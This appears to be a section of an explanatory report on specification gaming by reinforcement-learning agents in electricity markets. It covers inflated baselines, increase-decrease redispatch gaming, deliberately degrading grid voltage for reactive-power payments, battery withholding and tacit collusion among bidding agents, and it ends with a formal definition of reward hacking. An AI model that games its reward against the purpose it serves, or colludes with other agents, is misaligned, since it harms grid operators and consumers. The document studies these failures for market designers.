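Suppose a company's agent chooses which households to call, and its reward is the payments it collects. After a heatwave, the ten-day average still includes days of heavy air conditioning, so a household that has gone back to using 1 kWh might have a baseline of 2 kWh. Calling that household earns as much as persuading another to cut its use by 1 kWh, and may be more reliable because nobody has to respond. The agent could therefore learn to look for households whose baselines are too high instead of households that can reduce their use,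 although this too is a derived case.

### Two paper mills in Maine

Customers have inflated baselines in real programmes. In 2013 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued orders against two paper mills in Maine, Rumford Paper Company and Lincoln Paper and Tissue. Both had taken part in a demand response programme run by New England's grid operator and had on-site generators that normally supplied part of their electricity.

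According to FERC, each mill ran its generators less than usual during the few days that set its initial baseline, and bought more power from the grid instead. It then returned the generators to normal and collected payments for the apparent drop in grid consumption. Days on which the operator accepted a mill's offer didn't count towards the baseline, so a mill that offered a reduction every day could keep its inflated baseline for months, and $k$ in the formula above had no fixed limit.

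Rumford settled for a $10 million penalty and returned about $2.8 million. FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and return about $379,000, and Lincoln contested the order. Both schemes show that the loophole exists outside simulators and can be worth millions, but people planned them, so they aren't evidence about trained agents.

### Increase-decrease gaming

Day-ahead electricity markets in much of Europe do not account for bottlenecks in the lines inside a price zone. Once trading closes, the grid operator checks whether the lines can carry the scheduled power. If they can't, it pays some participants to consume or generate more or less than planned, which is called redispatch. The baseline for redispatch is often the customer's own plan, whereas demand response uses the customer's past consumption.

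Suppose a company charges electric cars behind a grid cable that is already at capacity between six and seven in the evening. The grid operator pays €100 per MWh for lower consumption in such hours.

1. The day before, the company buys 1 MWh for that hour at the market price of €80, although its cars don't need it then.
2. The operator adds up everybody's schedules and finds that the cable would be overloaded by 1 MWh.
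3. It pays the company €100 to cancel the purchase.
4. The company consumes nothing in that hour and keeps €20.

The cable ends up carrying what it would have carried if the company had never made the plan. This is increase-decrease gaming.

*Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) describes how a national trading platform in the Netherlands matches the company's offer with a buyer outside the congested area, and the grid operator covers any difference in price. If the outside buyer pays €75 for the MWh, the operator adds €25, which it eventually has to recover from its customers.

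Generators can also create a problem and be paid to fix it. A power station in an area with too much generation can sell more in the first market than the lines can carry, then be paid in the second to produce less. In an area with too little generation, it can hold back output in the first market, then sell that output in the second to relieve the shortage.

An agent that learns any of this has worked perfectly for its owner, because its reward was profit and it made a profit. But it defeats the grid operator's purpose. Whether the agent is gaming the redispatch payments depends on what the company would have done without them. If its cars really needed 1 MWh at six and could wait until midnight, the same €100 would buy a real reduction in load. The operator sees the same schedules and payments in both cases.

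The strategy doesn't require a large company either. In *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers*, Silani and Tindemans (2024) model a very large population of consumers who each anticipate the redispatch market. They prove that this game has a single equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no consumer gains by deviating alone. They also explain that anticipating this market can worsen congestion and bring consumers windfall profits at the operator's expense.

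### Agents that learned it

Van der Holst and colleagues say two studies show that agents can learn increase-decrease gaming during training without information about the network or other participants' costs. The evidence is stronger in one study than in the other.

The earlier one, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Energy Trading and Flexibility Services Provision* (2022), simulates a local market in which households with solar panels, batteries and other equipment trade energy with each other and sell services to grid operators. Each household learns from its own experience. The abstract reports that combining trading with these services brings economic benefits, and that the method outperforms earlier learning methods, but it doesn't mention gaming. A later study describes the participants as cooperative. The case for calling their behaviour gaming therefore rests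 on van der Holst and colleagues' interpretation.

The later study, *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues, 2025), has much more detailed evidence. It simulates ten companies, each managing generation and demand at one point of a medium-voltage network. The companies first trade energy for the next day. The grid operator then buys changes to their schedules to keep voltages and line loads within limits. Finally, a balancing market settles any difference between a company's schedule and what it delivers.

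Each company has two linked agents. The first decides how much of the company's available generation to offer in the energy market, and the second sets prices for changing the schedule afterwards. Zhang and colleagues trained them for 5,000 episodes on Dutch prices from 2020, then tested them on twelve other weeks of that year.

They compared two rewards for the first agent, one equal to the result of the energy market alone and the other to the company's total profit from all three markets. The table shows the average weekly results for one company with a lot of generation when the other nine kept the separate rewards.

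| Reward of the first agent | Energy market, compared with offering everything | Schedule changes and balancing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy market only | −€4.8 | €662.3 | €657.5 |
| Total profit | −€92.0 | €1,335.4 | €1,243.4 |

With the total-profit reward, the company held back generation in the first market and imported more expensive electricity. This cost it an extra €87 a week but earned it an extra €673 afterwards. In one test week, the grid operator bought 29.9 MWh of schedule changes from it instead of 17.8 MWh. The average price stayed at about €91 per MWh, but the highest price rose from €369 to €766. When all ten companies used the total-profit reward, their combined profit over the test weeks was 40.6 per cent higher than with separate rewards.

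The grid operator's purchases accounted for only part of the extra profit. Companies also earned the balancing price on any power they generated beyond their schedule, and the trained company exceeded its schedule mostly when that price was high. Its gain from the strategy also depended on its position in the network, falling from 143 per cent to 19 per cent after it swapped places with another company.

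The agents had less information than a conventional optimiser would need, but more than a real competitor has. When bidding, each agent had only its own data and market prices. During training, however, the part of the program that estimated future rewards had access to every company's observations and bids. The first agent decided only how much generation to hold back, so the exploit was one of the few things it could learn. Zhang and colleagues also designed the method to find profits across markets, which makes this a searched case. They call the behaviour arbitrage and plan to work next on detecting and preventing such conduct.

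*Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained agent with the equilibrium an earlier study had calculated for a small network with a day-ahead market and a redispatch market. Given the same choices as the participant in that calculation, the agent found the same strategy and earned 99.8 per cent of the calculated profit. Most of the money came from increase-decrease gaming.

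### Why training can miss the exploit

An agent doesn't always find this strategy, even when it is the most profitable. Zobernig, Tolstrup and colleagues found in *Model design for the analysis of market-based redispatch* that a standard learning algorithm sometimes did worse than simple rules. Overstating a plan loses money until the overstatement is large enough to change the congestion, so the first small steps towards the exploit lower the reward.

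Suppose the cable in the charging example still has room for 2 MWh, and each unneeded MWh that the operator doesn't cancel loses the company €40. The first 2 MWh cost it €80. Every further MWh overloads the cable and earns €20, so the plan makes a profit only above 6 MWh. An agent that adjusts its bids a little at a time would earn less at first and move back towards honest bidding. The researchers solved this by training the agent's behaviour in the two markets separately, while still rewarding it for the combined profit.

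The 2025 experiment had a similar difficulty after adding two markets for balancing power. An agent trained on all four markets from the start earned much less than one trained on them in stages. When another design let the operator use the same reserves for balancing and redispatch, the agent's profit fell slightly, although the researchers believed that higher profits were possible in theory. They suggest that the link between the agent's actions and the results had become harder to trace. An agent may therefore fail to exploit a market because the market is sound or because the training was too weak, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use learning agents as auditors.

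### A market for reactive power

In 2021 researchers used learning agents to search for weaknesses in another kind of market, one for reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing any work. Generators can adjust it to raise or lower the voltage around them. It is hard to transmit over long distances, so a grid operator with a voltage problem has to buy it from nearby suppliers.

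The simulation used a standard model of a rural network with 97 connection points. The agent controlled nine flexible loads at the end of one line, which made up about 12 per cent of the network's load capacity. The loads' owner also had nine generators there, with 4 per cent of the generation capacity. The agent had no control over these generators, which always offered their reactive power on fixed terms. It could only shift when the loads used power, within limits that kept each load's average consumption unchanged. Its reward was the generators' profit minus a penalty for commands the loads couldn't carry out, and it included no measure of the grid's condition.

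The researchers trained 15 agents independently for 200,000 steps each and tested them on twelve weeks of unseen data. For comparison, they also ran those weeks with the nine loads following their normal pattern. The table gives the agents' average result.

| | Normal consumption | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's profit from reactive power | Reference | +323% |
| Owner's market share | Reference | +39.5% |
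| Voltage below the limit | 0 | 3,103 |
| Voltage above the limit | 0 | 2 |
| Lines above their load limit | 3 | 2,216 |

All 15 agents learned to worsen the network's condition because the operator then had to pay the owner's generators to improve it. The last three rows count every affected point or line in each 15-minute interval, so a single interval can add several to the total. The limits were also strict, at 5 per cent from normal voltage and 60 per cent of a line's capacity, so an "overloaded" line wasn't necessarily close to failure.

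The weakness was in how the operator chose its purchases. Its program looked for the cheapest way to keep every voltage and line within limits. It treated those limits as absolute, so when the network came close to one, it bought whatever was needed to stay within it, at almost any price. Heavily loaded lines also kept out reactive power from further away, so only the owner's generators could help.

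The payment formula made this worse. A generator's payment rose with the square of the reactive power it supplied, from €500 an hour for one unit to €2,000 for two. Concentrating demand on a few generators therefore raised their income much faster than their sales, which helps explain why profit grew so much more than market share.

The researchers were deliberately looking for this kind of exploit and had expected this market to be vulnerable. They tripled all consumption in the model so that nine loads would be enough to cause trouble, which they admit was quite unrealistic. They also let the operator use only reactive power to fix the problem. Gains varied widely between the 15 agents, and a second learning algorithm found no exploit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much such a strategy would earn on a real network. Its strongest result is that agents with only local information,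 and no control over the bids, repeatedly found the same flaw.

The researchers suggest two remedies, which they didn't test. One is a network with more spare capacity. The other is to put a price on small breaches of the limits, so that the operator's program could allow a slight undervoltage for fifteen minutes when the alternative was an extreme bill.

### Better baselines, price caps and chance

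Zhou and colleagues found that more accurate baselines cut virtual reductions, but accuracy alone doesn't stop manipulation. Even a sophisticated forecast based on a customer's past consumption will be inflated by ten days of deliberate waste. Comparing customers with a similar group randomly left out of the programme would be safer, since customers can't inflate that group's consumption. This would measure the average reduction well, but each household's share of it poorly.

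Where participants declare their own plans, an operator can check whether the plans are believable. Van der Holst and colleagues point out that this check works less well when false plans stay within what the participant's equipment could do. For example, a charging company with thousands of cars can nearly always justify another MWh in the evening.

Price caps and long-term contracts make each false MWh less profitable. If the operator in the charging example paid €85 instead of €100, the company would keep €5 instead of €20. If the payment fell below €80, the trick would lose money, but a company with a real plan to charge at six might no longer find waiting worthwhile. Van der Holst and colleagues conclude that such measures narrow the price difference without fully removing the incentive.

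Another proposal is to choose at random among the participants who offer a reduction. Someone who has bought energy only to cancel it then risks being stuck with it. If the company loses €40 on an unneeded MWh that the operator doesn't select, and $q$ is its chance of selection, its expected profit is

$$20q - 40(1-q).$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above two thirds. Honest participants lose less when the operator passes them over, because they wanted the energy anyway. Van der Holst and colleagues cite two studies in which a little randomness reduced gaming without much loss of efficiency. But those results assume many participants, and a local network may have only one or two. An operator with a single supplier can't pass it over without leaving the cable overloaded.

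### Limiting the connection in advance

Van der Holst and colleagues test a remedy that works with a single supplier. Some Dutch customers accept a less secure connection in return for a lower network tariff. The grid operator may reduce their capacity for up to 15 per cent of the hours in a year, if it tells them before the day-ahead market closes. A company can't plan 12 MW of charging in an hour when its connection allows only 2 MW, so the limit prevents the false plan that someone would otherwise have to pay to cancel.

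The simulation has one company with two fleets of electric cars, 15,000 in total, on a standard model of a medium-voltage network. The company receives €100 for each MWh of charging it cancels, and the operator pays only the difference between that price and the price of the matching order from outside the congested area. The company and the operator each choose their moves with an optimisation program, so the gaming is found by search, without any learning. The table shows how much the limits reduced redispatch costs on 27 June 2023 when the company was gaming, both when the operator planned only for honest behaviour and when it anticipated the gaming.

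| Limited hours per connection and day | Operator expects honest plans | Operator anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 43.1% |

Only part of the saving of about 25 per cent is a saving on gaming. An operator that expected honest plans imposed limits only between two and four in the afternoon, when cheap electricity would have led the cars to charge together anyway. Most of the false demand from gaming came between five and seven in the evening. The difference between the two columns better measures what the operator gains by preparing for gaming, and it grows from about 6 percentage points with one limited hour to almost 16 with five.

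The figures also leave out the tariff discount that the operator gives in exchange for the right to impose limits. In the study, both sides know each other's aims and data, and the company knows in advance how its cars will charge. Van der Holst and colleagues therefore treat the results as upper bounds on how well either side could do.

With the limits in place, the company's own costs stayed about the same when the operator expected honest plans. They fell by 2 per cent when the operator anticipated gaming, because the limits kept the company from making some bad bets.

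### How much the gaming earns

Those bets were bad because the company had to buy energy before it knew the price. On 27 June it expected gaming to save it about €404. But the day-ahead price was close to the €100 that the company received for each cancelled MWh, so there was almost nothing to gain, and gaming raised the company's average costs by 16.4 per cent. The grid operator's costs also rose, so the company's loss did not protect the operator. An agent trained on many such days might learn to game less often.

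*Strategisches Dilemma in lokalen Redispatch Märkten* (Zobernig, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) examines another risk, that several participants together offer too much excess power. In its model, cheap power stations in the north sell to customers in the south through a line that is too small. Expensive southern stations set the day-ahead price as long as the northern ones don't offer enough to cover all demand. Under those conditions, the northern stations can sell more than the line can carry and earn €30 for each MWh that they don't have to produce. If their excess offers reach 10 MW in total, both the day-ahead price and the profit collapse.

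Two northern stations would share €294 an hour if each oversold 4.9 MW, but would earn nothing extra if each oversold 6 MW. Each therefore benefits if the other holds back. The researchers trained two agents in this situation at four levels of uncertainty, and concluded that uncertainty and the need to coordinate make the gaming much less attractive to long-term investors.

The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. At high uncertainty, the agents made larger offers, the price collapsed more often and profits varied more. Coordination was less of an obstacle. At every level of uncertainty, the agents reached more than 90 per cent of the best joint offer and split the profit almost evenly. Coordination might be much harder with twenty stations instead of two.

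How large the total damage seems also depends on what it is compared with. Voswinkel's *Quantifying The Worst Case Impact Of INC-DEC Gaming On A Redispatch Market* gives a preliminary figure of about 0.6 per cent for the worst-case increase in payments to generators. That is a percentage of everything generators earn. If they earned €10 billion a year, the increase would be €60 million, which could be a large addition to the cost of redispatch alone.

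## Agents whose own actions move the price

The agents in the redispatch simulations made money by changing what a grid operator had to buy. A large enough agent can also make money by changing the market price. A home battery is a price taker, which means it is too small to affect the price even if it sells everything it holds. A battery of several hundred MWh may be a price setter, whose sales push the price down and whose purchases push it up.

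Suppose a battery holds 8 MWh on an evening when supply is short. The price starts at €100 per MWh and falls by €10 for every MWh the battery sells, because each one replaces a more expensive source. If the battery sells $q$ MWh, its income is

$$q\,(100 - 10q).$$

Selling all 8 MWh lowers the price to €20 and earns €160, while selling only 5 MWh leaves the price at €50 and earns €250. The eighth MWh brings in €20 but lowers the price of the other seven by €10 each, so selling it costs the owner €50. An agent rewarded for profit therefore learns to hold energy back during a shortage, which is known as withholding.

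Supplying the missing 3 MWh from other sources costs about €105 if the prices reflect costs. Buyers lose much more. If they need 100 MWh in that hour and pay the same price for all of it, their bill rises from €2,000 to €5,000. The battery collects only €90 of the extra €3,000, and the other generators collect the rest.

An agent can learn this only if its trades change the simulated price. Many of the batteries in the earlier sections traded at recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. At a recorded price of €100 per MWh, the agent would learn to sell all 8 MWh for a simulated €800, but the same sale would earn €160 in this example's market.

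### Why withholding is hard to recognise

A battery that keeps 3 MWh may be saving it for later. If a battery could sell any amount an hour later at €50 per MWh and ignored its own influence on the price, it would also sell exactly 5 MWh now, because selling that much lowers the current price to €50. Someone who sees only the sale can't tell whether the battery is saving energy for later or withholding it to keep the price up. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) points out that a conventional generator's costs follow from a publicly known fuel price, whereas a battery's costs depend on what its energy might earn in the future. Grid operators therefore lack a clear test for withholding by batteries.

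*Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (2024) compares batteries run for profit with batteries run by a central operator, in a model with a day-ahead and a real-time market. The profit-seeking batteries sell less in total, move some of their trade into the real-time market and respond too weakly to sudden changes in demand. Even so, generation never costs more than it would without batteries. The model also includes two remedies, each aimed at a different distortion. Under one of them, the batteries' profits fall, but they withhold more and generation costs rise.

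*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) trained generating companies to maximise profit in a simulation of the UK market. The companies learned to bid at both the highest and the lowest prices allowed. When all accepted bids receive the same price, this can be a sound strategy, because low bids keep most of a company's plants running and a high bid may set the price they all receive. The average price stayed low when the market's price cap was below £190 per MWh, and began to rise with higher caps.

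Extreme bids can also result from poor learning. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, trained a generator's bidding agent against a competitor with fixed bids, so they could calculate the maximum possible profit. A valid bid had to offer successive blocks of output at prices that never decreased. When they enforced this rule by sorting or clipping the agent's raw output, the bids clustered near the price limits and profit settled about 31 per cent below the maximum. A method that could produce only valid bids came within about 3 per cent of the maximum. The training curves levelled off in every case, so a flat curve does not prove that an agent has found its best strategy.

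### Three explanations for a high price

When several sellers are learning, a high price can come from market power, collusion or poor learning. Suppose two owners with 4 MWh each sell into the evening market above. If both sell everything, the price is €20. If each chooses the amount that earns it the most given what the other sells, each sells about 3.3 MWh and the price is about €33. This higher price comes from ordinary market power and needs no coordination. If the two act like a single company, each sells 2.5 MWh and the price is €50.

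The table gives one owner's income for two of the possible choices.

| | Other owner sells 2.5 MWh | Other owner sells 3.5 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 2.5 MWh | €125 | €100 |
| Sell 3.5 MWh | €140 | €105 |

Selling 3.5 MWh always earns an owner more that evening than selling 2.5, but both owners earn more if both sell 2.5 than if both sell 3.5. If each expects the other to retaliate, they can both keep to 2.5 without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. An owner who sells more gains €15 once, then loses €20 every evening that both sell 3.5.

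Two agents with no memory can also end up at 2.5 MWh through bad luck. Suppose that early in training both happen to try 3.5 MWh on the same evening and earn €105 each, and on another evening both try 2.5 and earn €125. If they then stop experimenting, each will keep selling 2.5 MWh and never discover that selling 3.5 while the other sold 2.5 would have earned it €140. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites the term "genuine" for collusion that rests on reward and punishment, and "spurious" for collusion that occurs because the agents fail to find the profitable undercut. It proves that Q-learning agents can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens.

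### Do learning bidders collude?

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found high prices among agents that ran batteries. A few competing companies each managed batteries for many households, using independent Q-learning programs that received only past market prices and never communicated. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of the work, Abada and Lambin described the outcomes as collusive and suggested that such simple programs gave a lower bound on the problem. By 2023 they instead suggested that the agents might have explored too little.

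Later simulations support the second view. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) let Q-learning agents compete with final exploration rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The more the agents explored, the less they cooperated. With more sophisticated algorithms, the apparent collusion disappeared. One of these was an actor-critic program, which uses one neural network to choose actions and another to judge them. It also consistently earned more than Q-learning, so a company would have a reason to abandon the simpler program that keeps prices high. If the company kept using Q-learning, that choice might itself be a sign of collusion.

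Whether agents collude can also depend on what they can calculate. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes earlier work in which Q-learning agents saw the highest previous bid and calculated what other actions would have earned, which prevented collusive behaviour. In the example above, an agent with that ability would calculate the €140 instead of having to find it by chance.

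The best evidence for genuine collusion comes from Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. They trained four generator agents in a simulated network with seven connection points. In each round, each agent chose how steeply its asking price rose with its output. It then saw its own sales, its own profit, and the price at every point, but not its rivals' bids. The generators could supply 157 MW in total and demand never exceeded 96 MW, so any shortage came from the limited capacity of the lines.

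They ran 18 versions of this market for 100,000 rounds each, varying demand, the differences between the generators' costs, and whether the lines had limits. Prices ended modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much further above it with them, especially when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar.

They then put three suspicious cases through three tests:

1. They forced one agent to pursue short-term profit, to see whether the others would cut their prices, hurt its profit and later return to their old bids.
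2. They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future rewards, which should make collusion harder to learn.
3. They let each agent in turn switch to its most profitable immediate response, to see whether profits would rise at first and then fall below the learned level.

Two cases with low demand passed all three tests. The third, with medium demand, passed none, so its high price probably came from market power alone.

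The second test is weaker than this suggests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had expected prices and profits to fall in the retrained markets. The bids didn't fall consistently, but they counted the test as passed because the retaliation disappeared. The agents had apparently learned to retaliate, but much of the high price remained without retaliation, and the researchers attribute that part to limited line capacity. During training, the networks that evaluated the agents' actions could also use joint market information, which real competitors wouldn't have.

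These agents used an actor-critic algorithm, so a better algorithm doesn't always remove signs of collusion. Learning doesn't always raise prices, though. In *Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) simulated a German and Austrian market for reserve power. Market costs were lower with learned bids than with bids from two exact methods of calculating an equilibrium.

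### Testing a simulated outcome

A researcher can check for missed opportunities by freezing every agent except one and retraining that one. If $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s profit before retraining and $\pi_i'$ its profit afterwards, its relative gain is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\pi_i' - \pi_i}{\pi_i}\right).$$

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the two-battery example, an agent stuck at 2.5 MWh could raise its income by 12 per cent, from €125 to €140, by doing so.

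Xu and colleagues applied this test to ten generators in a standard simulated network with 39 connection points. They froze nine agents, retrained the tenth, and repeated this for each agent. The largest gain was 1.266 per cent, from $201,244 to $203,792, and the average was about 0.20 per cent. They concluded that the outcome was close to an equilibrium.

The true gains could be larger, because the retrained agent may not find its best response. Six of the ten earned less after retraining than before, so they had not found theirs, which would have earned at least as much as before. The formula counts these six as zero, although one of them lost about 2.7 per cent, more than twice the largest gain.

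Even a perfect score wouldn't show that prices are competitive. The two battery owners who each sell 3.3 MWh can't gain by changing how much they sell, but the price is €33 instead of €20. The test also doesn't rule out tacit collusion if the frozen agents remember past prices. They can no longer learn, but they can still respond to undercutting with retaliation they have already learned, which would make undercutting unprofitable.

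### Real batteries with the same software

Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, looked for coordination among real batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. Their owners often leave bidding to other companies' software. Two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

The study tests whether a battery's bids serve only its owner or also protect other owners who use the same software. If $\pi_{\text{own}}$ is the owner's profit and $\pi_{\text{same}}$ the profit of those other owners' batteries, the bids should maximise

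$$\pi_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{same}},$$

with $\lambda = 0$ for a purely selfish battery and $\lambda = 1$ for one that values the others' profit as much as its own. In the two-battery example, moving from 2.5 to 3.5 MWh earns the owner €15 more and costs the other owner €25. Software with $\lambda$ above 0.6 would therefore hold the energy back.

Eschenbaum first estimated the value of each battery's stored energy, because a battery might have been saving energy for later. He then lowered the price of some capacity that had been priced too high to sell, and recalculated the market result. In the evening peak, batteries often passed up sales that would have been profitable for their owners but would have hurt other owners using the same software. The estimate of $\lambda$ was close to 1. The effect appeared only where one supplier's software controlled more than about 30 per cent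 of the battery capacity that could influence the price.

Two checks make a coincidence less likely. The effect was concentrated in bids that the software changed within 15 minutes of delivery, when price forecasts are accurate, so it doesn't come from judging the bids in hindsight. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups of similar batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

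Withholding raised the price by about $1.28 per MWh in the median case and cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stayed fixed. In its *Wholesale electricity markets performance report* (2026), the Australian Energy Regulator found no sustained market power across the whole market, but it also found that automation and battery bidding make conduct harder to assess. The two results are compatible because the effect Eschenbaum found is limited to certain evening intervals.

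The bids don't show whether the software's designers gave it a joint objective or it arrived at the behaviour some other way. The case is strong evidence that automated bidding can weaken competition, but it doesn't establish that a trained agent exploited its reward.

### When everyone charges at three in the morning

Many small agents can together move the price or overload a line, even if none could alone. Suppose 1,000 houses each use 2 kW at the evening peak and 0.5 kW at three in the morning, when electricity is cheapest. If every house has the 5 kW battery from the earlier examples and an agent trained to lower its bill, all the batteries charge at three. Demand then rises from 0.5 MW to 5.5 MW, far above the old evening peak of 2 MW.

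Each agent has done what it was rewarded for, but a tariff meant to relieve the grid has created a worse peak. If the wholesale price reacts, electricity at three o'clock stops being cheap, and agents retrained on the new prices might then all move to four o'clock. Unlike withholding, this behavior doesn't profit anyone.

The problem depends on how much storage there is. With fewer than 300 batteries in the example, the night peak would stay below the old evening one. In *Coordinated energy management for a cluster of buildings through deep reinforcement learning*, Pinto, Piscitelli and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that uncoordinated agents in cities can still reduce peaks as long as storage is scarce, but they expect this to change as batteries and electric cars spread.

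In one study, researchers trained a single agent to run the heat and cold storage of four simulated buildings and rewarded it for keeping their combined demand even. Compared with hand-tuned rules, the agent cut the highest peak by up to 12 per cent and costs by about 4 per cent. *Enhancing energy management in grid-interactive buildings* (Pinto, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of learned control with a rule that followed the tariff in each building.

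| | Cost | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all four buildings | −3% | −10% |
| One cooperating agent per building | −7% | −14% |

These results show that coordination lowers peaks, but they don't measure how high selfish learning agents would push them, because both comparisons used fixed rules. Four buildings are also too small a sample to conclude much about a city. The simulated Dutch car fleets in the previous section were closer to the case of selfish learning agents, but an optimiser planned their charging, not a learning agent.

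Batteries that respond to a published balancing price could overshoot in the same way. In a hypothetical case, the grid is 50 MW short and 100 batteries of 1 MW each receive the same high price signal. All of them may discharge, turning the shortage into a 50 MW surplus. If the price then collapses and they all stop, the shortage returns.

### Bids that collect a payment rule

Companies sometimes design bids to collect money under a payment rule, with little regard for supplying useful power. In 2013 FERC, the US energy regulator, settled such a case with a trading arm of the bank J.P. Morgan. The company controlled power plants that were usually too expensive to run at market prices. FERC's investigators identified 12 bidding strategies, used in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012, that made grid operators pay the company premium rates outside the market.

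The strategies relied on make-whole payments. A grid operator sometimes needs a plant whose market income won't cover its costs, so it pays the difference. Suppose a plant costs $50 per MWh to run, the market price is $30, and the rules let the owner claim costs of up to $80. The plant stays off if the owner bids $50, but the operator's program switches it on if the owner bids below zero. The plant then earns $30 from the market and a $50 make-whole payment, a profit of $30 per MWh for power that a cheaper plant could have supplied.

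That example is much simpler than the real strategies, but it shows why a low bid can be profitable for an expensive plant. J.P. Morgan's company agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. Here, as at the Maine paper mills, people planned the strategy, but an agent rewarded for profit in a simulator with the same payment rules would have the same incentive.

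### Whose purpose fails

Like increase-decrease gaming, withholding isn't specification gaming from the point of view of a company that trained its agent to make money, but it can be for the market's designer. Market rules are also a specification. Their payments are meant to produce cheap and reliable supply, and an agent that withholds collects those payments while making supply more expensive. The same policy would plainly be specification gaming if a public grid operator had trained it using profit as a proxy for lower system costs.

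These agents can also fail to serve their owners. The agents stuck at 2.5 MWh keep prices high for buyers, but each also forgoes €15 it could earn immediately. Eschenbaum's batteries gave up profit for the benefit of competing owners. An owner might accept this if all owners gain in the long run, but one who bought the software to beat competitors could reasonably object.

An agent that finds such a strategy in a simulator can be useful to a market designer. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market* that grid operators simulate bidders before introducing new rules, so that they can find abuses and adjust the rules in time.

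### Rules for automated bidding

Regulators have so far focused on holding companies responsible for what their software does. Automated bidding now accounts for the vast majority of bid changes by Australian batteries and renewable plants, according to the AER's August 2026 bulletin, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services*. A company that breaks the market rules remains liable even if a program or an outside supplier wrote the bid, and the supplier may be liable too. The regulator expects bids made through a supplier to be independent and to reflect each company's own equipment and commercial aims. It considers the risk higher when a program sends bids straight to the market operator before the company can check them.

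The bulletin also suggests keeping logs of the inputs, decision logic and output behind each bid. For a battery, the log could include the value the program assigned to stored energy, which might help a regulator distinguish withholding from saving. The bulletin's advice is not binding. The AER began reviewing its formal guideline on bid changes in March 2026, then postponed further revisions until the timetable for a related market reform becomes clear. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper* (2026) argues that nobody can currently tell whether a generator changed its bid for a legitimate reason or only to raise its profit.

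Market-abuse rules revised in 2024 require traders in the European Union to notify regulators that they use algorithmic trading, according to *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* (2024) from ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly Q1 2026* (2026) describes two further laws, adopted in January 2026, on the reporting of trading data. Notification helps regulators decide which traders to examine, but learning agents may retaliate against each other without leaving any message or agreement for regulators to find.

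Publishing less information might make collusion harder. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the AEMC, which makes Australia's electricity market rules, recommends publishing only what efficient bidding requires and avoiding data that reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity. But since July 2025, the Australian market has published the total charge of each region's batteries every five minutes, and each battery's charge the next day. Eschenbaum found that after this change, batteries with the same software moved their bids more closely together. They also got better at saving energy for times of scarcity, so withdrawing the data could make useful arbitrage worse.

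## What the energy cases share with other reward failures

A household that stores its spare solar power and charges its battery at night usually lowers both its bill and the real cost of supplying it. Anyone who studied a thousand ordinary homes could therefore reasonably use the bill as a proxy for the cost. But during training, an agent tries behaviour that no ordinary household has tried, such as buying and reselling the same energy twelve times a day. Nobody had checked whether the proxy holds for such behaviour, and in this trading loop the agent can lower the bill without lowering the cost of supply.

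Inflated baselines and false charging plans follow the same pattern. The payment serves its purpose under ordinary behaviour, but optimisation leads the agent to behaviour that earns the payment without serving that purpose. Researchers outside energy have formalised this pattern mathematically, which helps to show how common the problem is and how much a designer learns from knowing that a reward is "hackable".

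### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, the one that trains the agent and the one that expresses what its designers want. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the first and $J_2(\pi)$ for its total under the second. The pair is hackable if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

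$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the agent's reward and harms the purpose.

For the home battery, let $J_1$ be the money earned under the tariff and $J_2$ the saving in real supply costs, both per day. Let $\pi$ leave the battery idle and $\pi'$ run the trading loop with an import price of €0.15 and an export price of €0.20. Under $\pi$, both $J_1$ and $J_2$ are zero. Under $\pi'$, the owner earns €1.80 but supply costs rise by €0.60, so the pair $(J_1, J_2)$ is hackable. If both prices always equalled the real cost of supply, $J_1$ and $J_2$ would be the same function, and no change of policy could raise one while lowering the other.

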